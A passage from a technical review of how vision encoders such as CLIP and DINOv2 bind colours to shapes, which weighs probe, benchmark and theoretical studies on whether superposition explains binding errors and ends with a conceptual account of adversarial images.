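There is some evidence for a low β. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL images of single coloured shapes and compared its internal vectors for every pair of colour-shape combinations. Objects that shared only a colour or only a shape had vectors of intermediate similarity. The full table of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from an additive code, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination had its own unrelated vector. These correlations do not give a value for β. A model that used an additive code for each object could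 also still tell the objects apart by recording where each one was.

A layer could do this with position tags, storing "red on the left" and "square on the left" instead of plain "red" and "square". *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that vision-language models bind features through a related scheme, a spatial index that does not depend on what the object is, and traces binding errors to failures of this index. Tags need fewer features than conjunctions when objects have many kinds of property. With 16 positions, the 270 properties would need 4,320 tagged features. Adding ten materials would raise that to 4,480, but would raise the number of conjunctions from 5,000 to 50,000. Either scheme would need superposition to fit all its features into 768 dimensions.

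Position tags would not be enough for CLIP's caption matching, though. CLIP scores a caption by its inner product with the image vector. The caption "a red square and a green circle" fits two arrangements, one with the red square on the left and one with it on the right, and the swapped caption, "a green square and a red circle", fits two others. Each tagged property, such as "red on the left", occurs once in each pair of arrangements. Any caption vector therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it cannot score both fitting pictures above both of the others. A decoder that multiplied "red on the left" by "square on the left" could tell the two pairs apart. An image vector could therefore contain the pairing of colors with shapes, without any interference, in a form that caption matching cannot use.

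### Objects that share properties

Early evidence that binding limits vision-language models came from tests borrowed from psychology. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always detected a single green circle among up to 50 red ones. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The number of objects alone therefore doesn't explain the errors.

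In another task, the models had to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They made more errors on scenes with more "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. Campbell and colleagues attribute these errors to interference, but by this they mean competition between objects that share properties. They did not measure feature directions and had no access to the commercial models' activations.

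A bare sum of properties would not explain the effect of triplets. Someone who knew only which colours and shapes were in the example above, and paired them at random, would describe the scene correctly two times out of three, because two of the objects are green and two are triangles. If the three objects had nothing in common, random pairing would be right only one time in six. A bare sum therefore predicts fewer errors when objects share properties, but the models made more. Their errors fit a code that keeps a partly separate record of each object but confuses similar records.

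Haputhanthri and colleagues observed something like this competition in Qwen2.5-VL, which attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. The binding errors disappeared when they trained models to give the coordinates of objects one at a time. Attending to one object at a time makes it clear which features belong together, but it also reduces the number of features the model processes at once, so the improvement is compatible with both interference and missing binding.

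### What CLIP's image vectors contain

CLIP's failure could begin in the image vector or in the comparison with the caption. To separate these possibilities, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on the image vectors alone. Each probe predicted the colour or other attribute of one kind of object in a scene with two objects. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on held-out compositions from three sets of rendered scenes, while caption matching on the same kinds of scene was close to guessing.

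The right baseline for these scores is about 50%, rather than the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours, because a probe with information about both colours but not which object had which would be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to report which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on the control image vectors reached 66%, so these encoders probably kept some information about the pairing. CLIP's 96% on the same scenes is far higher, which rules out a bare sum for scenes of this kind.

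It also rules out a code with only position tags, at least where positions vary independently of the attributes. By the same argument as for caption vectors, a linear probe on such a code could not name the square's colour correctly in all four arrangements. One of the three sets of scenes, PUG:SPARE, randomises positions for this reason, and the probes were right 95% of the time on it. CLIP's image vectors must therefore contain something that works like a conjunction feature.

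As the number of objects in a scene rose from two to many, the accuracy of probes on image vectors fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the accuracy of probes on text vectors stayed above 80%. Interference would produce such a decline, since more features are active together in crowded scenes, but so would a pairing code that covers only one or two prominent objects.

A second experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues is less conclusive than it looks, because a classifier could solve the task without information about which color goes with which shape. They trained a classifier on the image vectors to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. They argue that a bag of properties would hardly change when the red sphere appeared. But if the vectors kept a total for each property, a linear classifier could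 subtract the number of cubes from the number of red objects. The difference would be one with the red sphere and zero without it.

Koishigarina and colleagues then tried to repair the matching step. They kept both of CLIP's encoders fixed and multiplied every text vector by one matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. On held-out rendered scenes, accuracy rose from 58%, 53% and 50% to 95%, 97% and 94%. Both vectors therefore already contained the pairing, in forms that the original score could not compare. The gains on photographs were smaller. With a matrix trained on COCO photographs, accuracy on the attribute questions of the ARO benchmark rose from 63% to 69%. Classification of single objects became slightly worse.

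This repair rules out one version of the superposition explanation, in which overlap inside the image vector destroys the pairing in simple two-object scenes. Interference could still occur in the matching step. CLIP's score uses the caption vector to read the image vector, so changing the caption vector can remove interference as well as align the caption with the stored pairing.

In crowded scenes, the loss begins on the image side. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures with 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Each picture has a feature code, which is a list of 16 yes-or-no entries, one for each colour and shape, and an object code, which is a list of 64, one for each combination. On the test pictures, the object code contains 39.9 bits of information and the feature code only 7.0. Knowing every colour and shape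 present would therefore still leave about 33 bits of the object code unknown.

They define binding information as the reduction in uncertainty about the object code, O, that comes from knowing the representation, Z:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. They estimated the second term from the loss of trained probes. Since a probe may miss information that is present, the results are lower bounds. The table gives these bounds for DINOv2-Large, a later version of DINO.

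| Readout | Share of all binding information | Share of what the feature code leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the summary token | 14% | 1% |
| Quadratic probe on the summary token | 45% | 38% |
| Deep network on the summary token | 49% | 42% |
| Attention probe on the patches | 92% | 94% |

The patches contain almost all the information, but probes recovered less than half of it from the summary token, and most of what they recovered required multiplying activations. A quadratic probe that used one set of weights for each colour and another for each shape did nearly as well as one with separate weights for every combination. A code with position tags would give this result, because a probe can read the pairing from such tags only by multiplying them. Huang and colleagues did not test for tags, however.

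CLIP ViT-L/14 had similar losses. Probes using both its summary token and the average of its patches recovered 48% of the information beyond the feature code in pictures with seven colours and seven shapes. The figure for DINOv2-Large was 42%. A mismatch with text cannot explain DINOv2's loss, because it is not trained to match images to captions.

Interference between conjunction features could explain the loss in the summary token, but so could training that never rewards the encoder for keeping the pairing. A token in a network of this size has 1,024 dimensions, so the 64 combinations in these pictures would fit on perpendicular directions if the encoder had little else to represent. Width is also not the only limit, since probes recovered 56% instead of 48% from a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes larger images but has vectors of the same width.

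### Swapped colours in newer encoders

Newer encoders have the same weakness. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 encoders that score images against captions, including versions of CLIP and the newer SigLIP-2. The benchmark has 1,776 pairs of realistic synthetic images. The images in each pair differ by one edit, which changes about 8% of the pixels on average. Each image has its own caption, so each pair has two correct matches and two incorrect ones. A model passes a pair only if both correct matches score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time.

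When the edit changed the colour of one object, the encoders passed 17% to 52% of the time. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8% of the time. The other, DreamLIP, was trained on detailed captions generated by another model and passed 18.6% of the time. Every encoder did worse on swaps than on single changes, by 16 to 36 percentage points. Since both tests used the same scenes, the encoders must detect colours better than they assign them to objects.

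Delisle and Perona interpret scores far below 16.7% as a systematic preference for the wrong assignment. But missing binding alone would also produce such scores. Suppose a model always gives one caption a slightly higher score than the other, whichever image it sees, and likewise prefers one of the images whatever the caption. Let 2m be the extra score that a correct match gets from the pairing itself. The model passes only if

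2m > |caption gap| and 2m > |image gap|

where the gaps are the sizes of these fixed preferences. For a bare sum m is zero, so the model never passes. Such preferences do exist. On another benchmark, Delisle and Perona found that a small version of CLIP recognised "on" as the correct word 92% of the time and "under" only 22% of the time. The low scores on swaps are therefore what one would expect if m is close to zero, which could be due to missing binding or to heavy overlap between conjunctions.

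Some errors can't be explained just by a failure to record which colour goes with which object. Sbrolli and colleagues tested 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families and found failures of colour binding in all of them, though SigLIP models did better. They also report that the models were highly susceptible to wrong captions that repeat a colour or an object, such as "a red cube and a red cube" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. A model that simply added up the colours and shapes at equal strength would reject this caption, because it leaves out "blue" and "sphere".

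These errors could come from interference or from one object dominating the image vector. Even if all four directions are perpendicular, the repeated caption gets the higher cosine once the cube's properties are more than about 2.4 times as strong as the sphere's. Crowded or realistic backgrounds also made colour binding worse in these tests, which fits both explanations.

### A study of CLIP's neurons

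Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect superposition inside CLIP with its failures on combinations. They created 500 images, each containing one to five simple objects. The objects came in five shapes, six colours and five positions, giving 16 features. They ran the images through CLIP ViT-L/14 and recorded the outputs of its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They treat each of the 24,576 outputs (1,024 in each of 24 blocks) as a neuron.

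For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most strongly and counted how often each feature occurred in them. They divided each feature's count by the total for all 16 features to get the neuron's affinity for that feature, aᵢ. They then calculated the entropy of the affinities, −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is low when a few features account for most of the counts. The rest of the analysis used only the 1,000 most selective neurons, those with the lowest entropy.

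Some of these neurons responded to several features. One in block 16 responded to squares, circles and the colour pink, and one in block 22 to circles, pentagons and objects in the middle. To measure how far two features f and g share neurons, they calculated

S(f, g) = Σₙ (a_f + a_g) / Σⱼ aⱼ

where the outer sum runs over the 1,000 neurons and the inner one over the 16 features.

They compared S with two measures of CLIP's final image vectors. The first was the distance between the two features' centroids, where a centroid is the average vector for a feature. The second was the misclassification rate, the share of image vectors whose nearest centroid belonged to the wrong feature. Feature pairs with a higher S tended to have closer centroids and more misclassifications. They call this correlation weak, say it needs further investigation, and give no coefficient. Yet they conclude that superposition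 is "a key bottleneck" for binding objects and attributes, which is a much stronger claim.

### What the score S measures

The score S does not measure sharing. A neuron's affinities sum to 1 by definition, so the denominator is always 1 and the score reduces to

S(f, g) = T_f + T_g

where T_f is the total affinity for feature f across all the neurons. The score is one feature's total plus the other's, whether or not the same neurons contribute to both.

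A layer with two neurons and two features can have the same S whether or not the features share neurons. If one neuron responds only to red and the other only to square, their affinities are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each feature has a total of 1, so S is 2. If both neurons respond equally to both features, each neuron's affinities are (0.5, 0.5), and S is still 2. Adding up the products a_f a_g instead would distinguish the two cases, giving 0 for the dedicated neurons and 0.5 for the shared ones.

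The 16 totals always add up to 1,000, so the average of S across the study's 120 pairs of features must be 125, however much the neurons share. All 120 values of S also depend on just these 16 totals, so the scatter plots contain much less independent evidence than their number of points suggests.

S reflects how often a feature occurs in the images that activate the selected neurons. Each object has one of six colours and one of five shapes, so if all colours are equally likely and so are all shapes, a given colour appears less often than a given shape. Pairs of colours would then tend to have a lower S than pairs of shapes, even if no neuron responded more to some colours or shapes than to others. If CLIP also places colours further apart than shapes, S would correlate with distance for reasons unrelated to shared neurons.

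Choosing neurons by low entropy also favours those that prefer a combination of properties over those dedicated to one. Every object has a colour, a shape and a position, so a neuron that responds only to red has an affinity for red of at most one third. The rest is split among the shapes and positions of the red objects, and if they are evenly spread, the entropy is about 2.2. A neuron that responds only to red squares in the centre would have three affinities of one third and an entropy of about 1.1. The selection method therefore partly explains why Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found neurons with several preferences among those they selected.

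The misclassification rate does not test binding either. In the code with four perpendicular directions, the vectors for "red" and "green" are well separated, so a nearest-centroid test on single objects would make no errors, yet the code fails on every swap. The distances and the misclassification rates also come from the same image vectors, and closer centroids usually lead to more misclassifications, so the two correlations are not independent evidence.

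The proposed mechanism also predicts errors that CLIP rarely makes. If a shared neuron made CLIP mistake "red" for "square", a red circle would look partly square to CLIP even when it was the only object. CLIP makes few errors on single objects, so any confusion between features would have to be weak enough to matter only when several objects are present.

The study's choice of units is a further problem. An MLP's hidden layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and its output layer forms weighted sums of the hidden units. The study used the output layer, where mixed responses could come from a rotation of the features alone. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not train an SAE, so they could not measure how much feature directions overlap. They also did not change activations to test whether CLIP's errors would change.

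A repeat of the study could fix several of these problems with little extra work by replacing S with the sum of products, controlling for how often each feature occurs, and counting errors on swapped captions for each pair of features.

### Predicting binding errors from SAE directions

As of October 2026, no known study predicts CLIP's binding errors from overlaps between SAE directions, although a search of preprints may have missed one. The closest method comes from Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They combine overlap and co-activation in one number, the effective interference between latents i and j:

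Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the inner product of the two dictionary directions, π is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose M is 1 for two pairs of latents. A pair with ρ = 0.5 whose latents are both active on one input in 10,000 has an effective interference of 0.00005. A pair with ρ = 0.05 whose latents are both active on one input in ten has an effective interference of 0.005, 100 times as large.

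This average would be the wrong measure for predicting errors on a particular picture, because when the rare pair does occur, its overlap disturbs the readings ten times as much as the common pair's. A study of binding errors would therefore need ρ and the latent values on each picture, without the factor π. Such a study is possible because Costa and Tolooshams report the three factors separately. They also caution that the sign of the effective interference does not show whether it helps or harms the model.

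They tested the method on SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and did not examine binding. The overlaps they measured also depended on the SAE's design. Designs with tighter constraints on the encoder had less overlap between latents that were active together. A prediction for CLIP therefore needs to hold across several SAE designs.

For CLIP, such a study could estimate directions for colours, shapes and their combinations in the final image vector, and use them to predict the margin between the correct and the swapped caption for each pair of objects. If the vector doesn't encode which colour goes with which shape, the margin should be near zero for every swap. If interference between conjunction features is responsible, swaps where those features overlap more should fail more often, other things being equal.

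## Overlap between concepts and recognition of unseen combinations

A picture of a single object poses no binding problem, because its colour can only belong to its one shape. A model can still misclassify the colour or shape if the combination is new. To test this, researchers freeze the vision encoder, train one linear readout for colour and another for shape on some of the pairings, and then test both on the held-out pairings. Suppose the colour readout is trained on green circles, red circles and red squares, and then classifies a green square as red. Overlap between the directions for colour and shape could cause this mistake, so the task can test whether overlap causes errors when binding is not a factor.

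Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what an encoder's vectors must look like for linear readouts to recognise unseen combinations. They call colour and shape concepts, and "red" and "square" values. With k concepts of n values each, there are nᵏ combinations, and no training set will contain most of them. The analysis applies to CLIP because the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a person" acts as a linear readout, and the same caption has to work on a cat sitting on a person and on a person sitting on a cat.

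The theory describes each image with one value per concept. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that these values cannot show which attribute belongs to which object, so their results do not cover images such as a red square beside a green circle.

### Three requirements

Uselis and colleagues require three properties of an encoder and the readouts trained on it. Divisibility means that for every combination, there is some region of the vector space that the readouts would label as that combination. Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations give the right answer on all the others. Stability means that retraining on a different permitted set does not change the probabilities the readouts assign. For example, retraining should not make the readouts assign a higher probability to "dog" when the picture shows a cat.

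Transferability already implies divisibility, but the paper lists divisibility separately because it sets a minimum number of dimensions. The paper describes stability as an idealisation that real models may only approximate.

### A green square that reads as red

In a small example, a green circle has the vector (0, 0). Changing green to red adds (1, 0), and changing the circle to a square adds (0.6, 0.8). Both changes have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6.

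| Picture | Vector |
|---|---|
| Green circle | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Green square | (0.6, 0.8) |

The colour readout is trained on every picture except the green square. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the standard loss for a two-way choice, converges to the largest-margin boundary, the one furthest from the nearest examples on either side. The red picture nearest to the green circle is the red circle, so the boundary runs halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 0.5. The green square has a first coordinate of 0.6, so the readout classifies it as red. If changing the shape had added the perpendicular vector (0, 1) instead, the green square would have been at (0, 1), and the readout would have classified it correctly.

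Leaving the red square out of training gives a different result with the same four vectors. The readout now trains on two green pictures, which show how the vector moves when only the shape changes. The reading with the largest margin is 0.8x − 0.6y, where x and y are the two coordinates, and the boundary is at 0.4. This reading is 0 for both green pictures and 0.8 for both red ones, including the red square.

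A linear readout can therefore recover the colour from the vectors for all four pictures. The error on the green square requires both overlapping directions and training examples that can be classified without correcting for the overlap. Linear probes failed for a related reason in the synthetic tests with shifted combinations, but there the layer also had more features than dimensions. Here there are two concepts in two dimensions, so overlap can cause errors on new combinations even when there are enough dimensions to avoid it.

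With only two concepts, the overlap has to be large to cause this error. The readout misclassifies the green square when the inner product of the colour and shape changes is more than half the squared length of the colour change. If the cosine between the two changes were 0.1, the shape change would have to be more than five times as long as the colour change.

Small overlaps can add up when there are more concepts. Suppose there are six concepts, one of which is colour, and the training set has one green picture and six red ones. The red pictures show a standard object and five variants, each changed in a different one of the other five concepts. If all the changes have length 1 and each of the five overlaps with the colour change by 0.1, a green picture with all five changes lies exactly on the boundary. In a real encoder, some overlaps would be negative and would partly cancel this effect.

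### Why the parts must be perpendicular

Uselis and colleagues proved that all three requirements can hold only if the changes are perpendicular. The proof assumes that each concept has two values, and that the readouts are linear and trained by gradient descent to the largest margin. It also assumes one of two rules for which training sets are permitted. With k concepts, the first rule allows any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. The second allows sets of k + 1, consisting of one combination and the k variants that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both rules give training sets of three combinations out of four. With six, the first gives sets of 33 out of 64, and the second gives sets of 7.

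Under these assumptions, the vector for a combination c is a sum of one part per concept:

z_c = Σᵢ u(i, cᵢ)

Here u(i, cᵢ) is the part for concept i when it has the value cᵢ. The change from one value to the other is also perpendicular across concepts:

[u(i, 1) − u(i, 0)] · [u(j, 1) − u(j, 0)] = 0 for i ≠ j

The argument is easy to follow for colour and shape. Leaving out one of the four pictures leaves its colour with a single example, and the largest-margin boundary always puts a lone example exactly on the margin. The readings can be scaled so that the margin is at −1 for green and +1 for red. Each picture is the lone example when the other picture of its colour is left out. Stability requires the readout to be the same whichever picture is left out, so both green pictures must read exactly −1 and both red ones exactly +1. Shape therefore has no effect on the colour reading, and by the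 same reasoning colour has no effect on the shape reading.

The colour readout's weights point along the shortest line between the two colours. Let v be the step along that line from green to red. From a lone green circle, v leads to the red circle, the red square or a point between them, so it can't make the picture look less square. From a lone red circle, −v leads to the green circle, the green square or a point between them, so it can't either. Both can hold only if v leaves the shape reading unchanged, so v must lead from the green circle to the red circle, and likewise from the green square to the red square. Changing the colour therefore adds the same vector whatever the shape, so each picture's representation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Changing the shape doesn't alter the colour reading, so the vector it adds must be perpendicular to v.

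Conversely, if the parts add up to the whole representation and are perpendicular across concepts, every permitted training set gives readouts that work on all the combinations.

Much of the result depends on stability. When stability is not required, Uselis and colleagues can construct vectors that linear readouts classify perfectly but that no sum of per-concept parts fits well. The theorem also requires success on every permitted training set, so an encoder with overlapping concepts could still do well in practice. The example with an overlap of 0.6 works when the red square is missing from the training data and fails when the green square is missing, so the outcome in practice depends on which combinations the real training data lack.

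### How many dimensions the concepts need

Linear readouts need at least one dimension per concept to classify every combination, so d ≥ k for d dimensions and k concepts. For example, three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough.

This minimum doesn't depend on how many values each concept has. An encoder could give each concept its own axis and place the values at 1, 2, 3 and so on along it, and a linear readout could then pick the nearest value. More dimensions are needed if each readout must give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch. For k concepts with n values each, that takes 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, so six concepts with ten values each need 55 dimensions instead of 6.

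Uselis and colleagues checked how close training comes to the minimum number of dimensions by optimising vectors and readouts directly, without images. With softmax cross-entropy, which resembles CLIP's loss, reaching 99% accuracy required about k dimensions. With a separate yes-or-no loss for each value, as in SigLIP, it required about 2k. Restricting the vectors to length 1 added roughly one more dimension.

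The bound d ≥ k assumes that every combination of concepts can occur, so it does not rule out superposition. If each concept is either present or absent, linear readouts need k dimensions to be right on all 2ᵏ combinations. With fewer dimensions, as in superposition, they must get some combinations wrong, though these may be rare.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close trained encoders come to this structure. They tested several versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO on three image sets that contain every combination of values. PUG-Animal has 39,168 images of rendered animals that vary in species, background, size and texture. dSprites has 180,000 images of simple shapes that vary in six ways, and MPI3D has 64,800 images of real objects that vary in seven.

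They estimated the part for each value, such as "red", by averaging the centred vectors of all the images with that value. They then scored how well the parts add up to the actual vectors:

R² = 1 − Σ_c |z_c − Σᵢ u(i, cᵢ)|² / Σ_c |z_c − z̄|²

where z̄ is the average vector. A score of 1 means that the parts add up exactly. They first projected the vectors onto the directions that trained readouts use, to remove information unrelated to the concepts, and rescaled them so that every remaining direction had the same variance.

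Without the rescaling, one strong concept can hide the absence of another. In a two-dimensional illustration, a representation with no information about the second concept scored 0.991 without rescaling and 0.564 with it. A middling score can therefore mean that some directions are almost perfectly additive and others aren't additive at all.

The trained encoders mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. The sum of parts therefore explains about half of the rescaled variance. For two encoders, Uselis and colleagues found that the remaining variance was spread over many directions, with no small group dominating.

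To test recognition of unseen combinations, Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and measured their average accuracy on others. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on all three image sets. The same trend appeared when training covered anything from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was already close to 100%, and when caption vectors replaced the trained readouts. They show the relationship in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient, so the evidence supports a consistent direction but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

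This correlation uses R², which measures only whether the parts add up, not whether they overlap. The four vectors in the example above have an R² of 1 although their changes overlap by 0.6. An encoder could therefore have an R² of 1 and still misclassify the green square as red. The proof needs both properties, but the comparison with accuracy tests only whether the parts add up.

Other differences between the encoders could also explain the trend. A larger model trained on more images may have more additive vectors and, for separate reasons, be more accurate. An untrained version of CLIP scored low on both measures, which shows that the architecture alone is not responsible but does not separate the possible causes among trained models. Both measures also depend on the same readouts, because R² is calculated from them and the other measure is their accuracy. R² rose when the readouts were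 trained on more combinations, although the ranking of the encoders stayed the same.

### How much the concepts overlap

Uselis and colleagues measured overlap separately, as the average absolute cosine between the directions of two values. The overlap between values of different concepts, such as a colour and a shape, was between 0.09 and 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one. The overlap between two values of the same concept was about 0.54.

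A cosine of 0.1 is small, but it is larger than the average absolute cosine between random directions, which would be between 0.02 and 0.04 in spaces of 384 to 1,280 dimensions, the range for these encoders' vectors. In the two-concept example, an overlap of 0.1 between changes of equal length would move the reading for the green square a tenth of the way from green to red, and the readout would still be right. Overlap of this size could cause errors only if several concepts shifted the reading in the same direction or one concept had much longer parts than another.

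Part of the similarity within a concept comes from how it is calculated. Uselis and colleagues subtract the concept's average before comparing directions. With two values, this makes the directions exactly opposite, and with three evenly spaced values, it gives an absolute cosine of 0.5. Several concepts in these image sets have only two or three values. The gap between similarity within and across concepts was smaller on ImageNet-AO, a set of images described by an adjective and a noun, where they used 80 of each. For a large version of CLIP, the average similarity was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective.

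The example suggests a more direct test of whether overlap matters, which is to leave each pairing out of the readout's training data in turn, using the same encoder, and compare the size and direction of the errors with the measured overlap. If "red" and "square" overlap positively, a readout trained without green squares should be biased towards red when tested on them, and one trained without red circles should be biased towards green. Leaving out red squares or green circles should produce no such bias. If the overlap is negative, the bias should appear for red squares and green circles instead. A general weakness on new combinations would not produce this pattern.

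### Overlap among the values of one concept

Concepts can be perpendicular while the values within each are in superposition, so low overlap between colour and shape is not evidence against superposition in an encoder. For example, an encoder could place twenty colours along a single axis and still satisfy every condition of the theorem's extension to many values. If each colour counts as a feature, twenty features share one dimension and their directions overlap as much as possible, yet a decoder that picks the nearest colour recovers all of them. Shi and colleagues measure the degree of superposition by the number of recoverable features per dimension, which is twenty in this case.

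Ivanov and colleagues describe two reasons why features might share dimensions. In what they call incidental interference, unrelated features can share dimensions to save space because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, related features, such as the days of the week, can share dimensions because their arrangement represents how they are related. Colours on one axis would be an example of structural interference. The superposition explanation of CLIP's errors usually assumes incidental interference, but the measurements of cosines within a concept cannot distinguish the two.

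The overlap among colours is harmless when an image has only one object, since an object has one colour, but it can cause errors when there are two. Suppose red, green and blue lie at 1, 2 and 3 on an axis, and the encoder adds the values of the objects' colours. A red object and a blue one then total 4, as do two green ones. The theorem permits this because it assigns each image one value per concept, so an encoder could pass every single-object test and still confuse the colours in a scene with two objects.

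### Small image networks with different bottlenecks

Experiments that change the network can give better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing encoders, provided they change the overlap and little else. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) relates interference to the design of image classifiers with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. Such networks are built from bottlenecks, blocks that pass activations through a narrow layer to save computation. The study compares inverted bottlenecks, which widen a narrow input and then narrow it again, with sandglass bottlenecks, which do the reverse, and with blocks modelled on the ConvNeXt network.

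The researchers looked for interference using an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its softmax weight. It turns activations of 4, 1, 1 and 1 into about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and turns four activations of 4 into four values of 1. It therefore keeps a strong activation that stands alone, nearly removes weak ones beside it, and shrinks activity spread evenly. This should do more harm to a network that depends on many weak, overlapping signals.

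The researchers conclude from these comparisons that MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and a version of MobileNeXt improve little with size because they rely on interference, which works poorly with so few parameters. They report that an architecture designed to avoid interference scaled better on ImageNet, especially at the smallest sizes.

The comparison changed more than overlap. Different bottlenecks put the narrow layer and the nonlinear steps in different places, which affects what the network can compute and how easily it trains. SoLU is a flawed test for a similar reason. It also weakens perpendicular features that are spread over several units, so a loss of accuracy does not have to come from overlapping directions. The paper describes understanding superposition in tasks such as ImageNet classification as nearly impossible. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network recognizes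 unseen combinations.

### Splitting neurons at a fixed number of parameters

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a more controlled change that replaces each neuron with several sparser ones and divides its connections among them, so the number of nonzero parameters stays the same. The main experiments use logical formulas whose clauses combine simple true-or-false conditions called literals. One version of the method keeps a clause's literals together when it splits a neuron, and another divides the connections at random. The study also reports accuracy gains for classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input.

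The table gives two measures of superposition for networks that began with eight neurons, averaged over five runs. Higher capacity and lower similarity between neurons both indicate less superposition.

| Literals | Measure | Original | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Total feature capacity | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| 12 | Similarity between neurons | 0.332 | 0.230 | 0.243 |
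| 32 | Total feature capacity | 3.94 | 6.98 | 6.85 |
| 32 | Similarity between neurons | 0.291 | 0.150 | 0.171 |
| 60 | Total feature capacity | 5.58 | 10.79 | 10.90 |
| 60 | Similarity between neurons | 0.275 | 0.145 | 0.142 |

Random splits did about as well as splits by clause. The clearest difference in capacity came at 128 literals, where splits by clause averaged 16.87 and random splits averaged 13.80. The gain therefore doesn't depend much on separating the right features. It may be that any reduction in the number of features per neuron helps, or that the extra neurons help for reasons unrelated to interference.

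Both measures would improve to some extent even if the network learned nothing new. The usual definition of the capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

which is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and 0.5 for each of two features that share an axis. The total can't exceed the number of neurons. If the study uses this definition, eight neurons could not reach a total above 8 however well they arranged their features, so part of the increase comes from a higher ceiling.

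The similarity between neurons would also fall automatically. Suppose two neurons have a cosine of 0.275, and each neuron's connections are split randomly between two new neurons. A new neuron from one original and a new neuron from the other share about a quarter of the connections the originals shared, and each has about half the squared length of its original. Their cosine is therefore about half of 0.275, or 0.14, which is close to the 0.142 measured with 60 literals. That measurement is also of similarity between neurons, not between feature directions.

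Splitting neurons changes both the overlap and the number of nonlinear units, and more units let a network compute more complicated functions with the same number of parameters. In the experiment on CLIP embeddings, CLIP's vectors are only the input to the classifier. The directions inside CLIP don't change, so the gain also can't show whether their overlap causes CLIP's own mistakes.

A fairer comparison would use two networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero parameters, but with connections arranged so that features share neurons more in one than in the other. Experiments on adversarial images need a similar control for width. To test recognition of unseen combinations, the comparison would also have to withhold some pairings of concepts from training and measure whether the network with less sharing does better on those pairings in particular.

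## Adversarial images as a test of the interference explanation

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. The alteration is called a perturbation, and researchers limit its size. A common limit lets each colour value change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people wouldn't notice. Researchers usually find perturbations by following the gradient of the classifier's loss.

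On ordinary images, the few terms of interference partly cancel, but an attacker can search for a change that makes thousands of small terms push one reading in the same direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that such a change can activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. Adversarial images are therefore a good test of whether overlap can cause errors, but not of whether it causes CLIP's errors on a red square beside a green circle, because nobody chose that picture to maximize interference.

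### How small changes add up

In the earlier example of 20,000 random feature directions in 1,024 dimensions, with 10 features active at strength 1, the list of feature strengths has length √10, or about 3.2. An attacker who may change this list by a tenth of its length, 0.32, wants to raise the reading of one absent feature. If no directions overlapped, the best option would be to spend the whole change on that feature, and its reading would rise by 0.32. With overlap, the attacker can also change every other feature slightly, in proportion to its overlap with the target. The reading then rises by about

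0.32 × √(1 + 20,000/1,024) ≈ 1.4

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would report the feature as present, although its true strength has risen by only 0.07 and the other features have typically changed by 0.002. A random change of the same length would usually move the detector's reading by about 0.01, so a network can be reliable under random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

This attacker can set every feature directly, even to negative strengths, whereas someone who alters pixels can produce only the feature changes that the network's earlier layers allow. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that the damage can build up through the network, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next.

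### Vulnerability in toy networks

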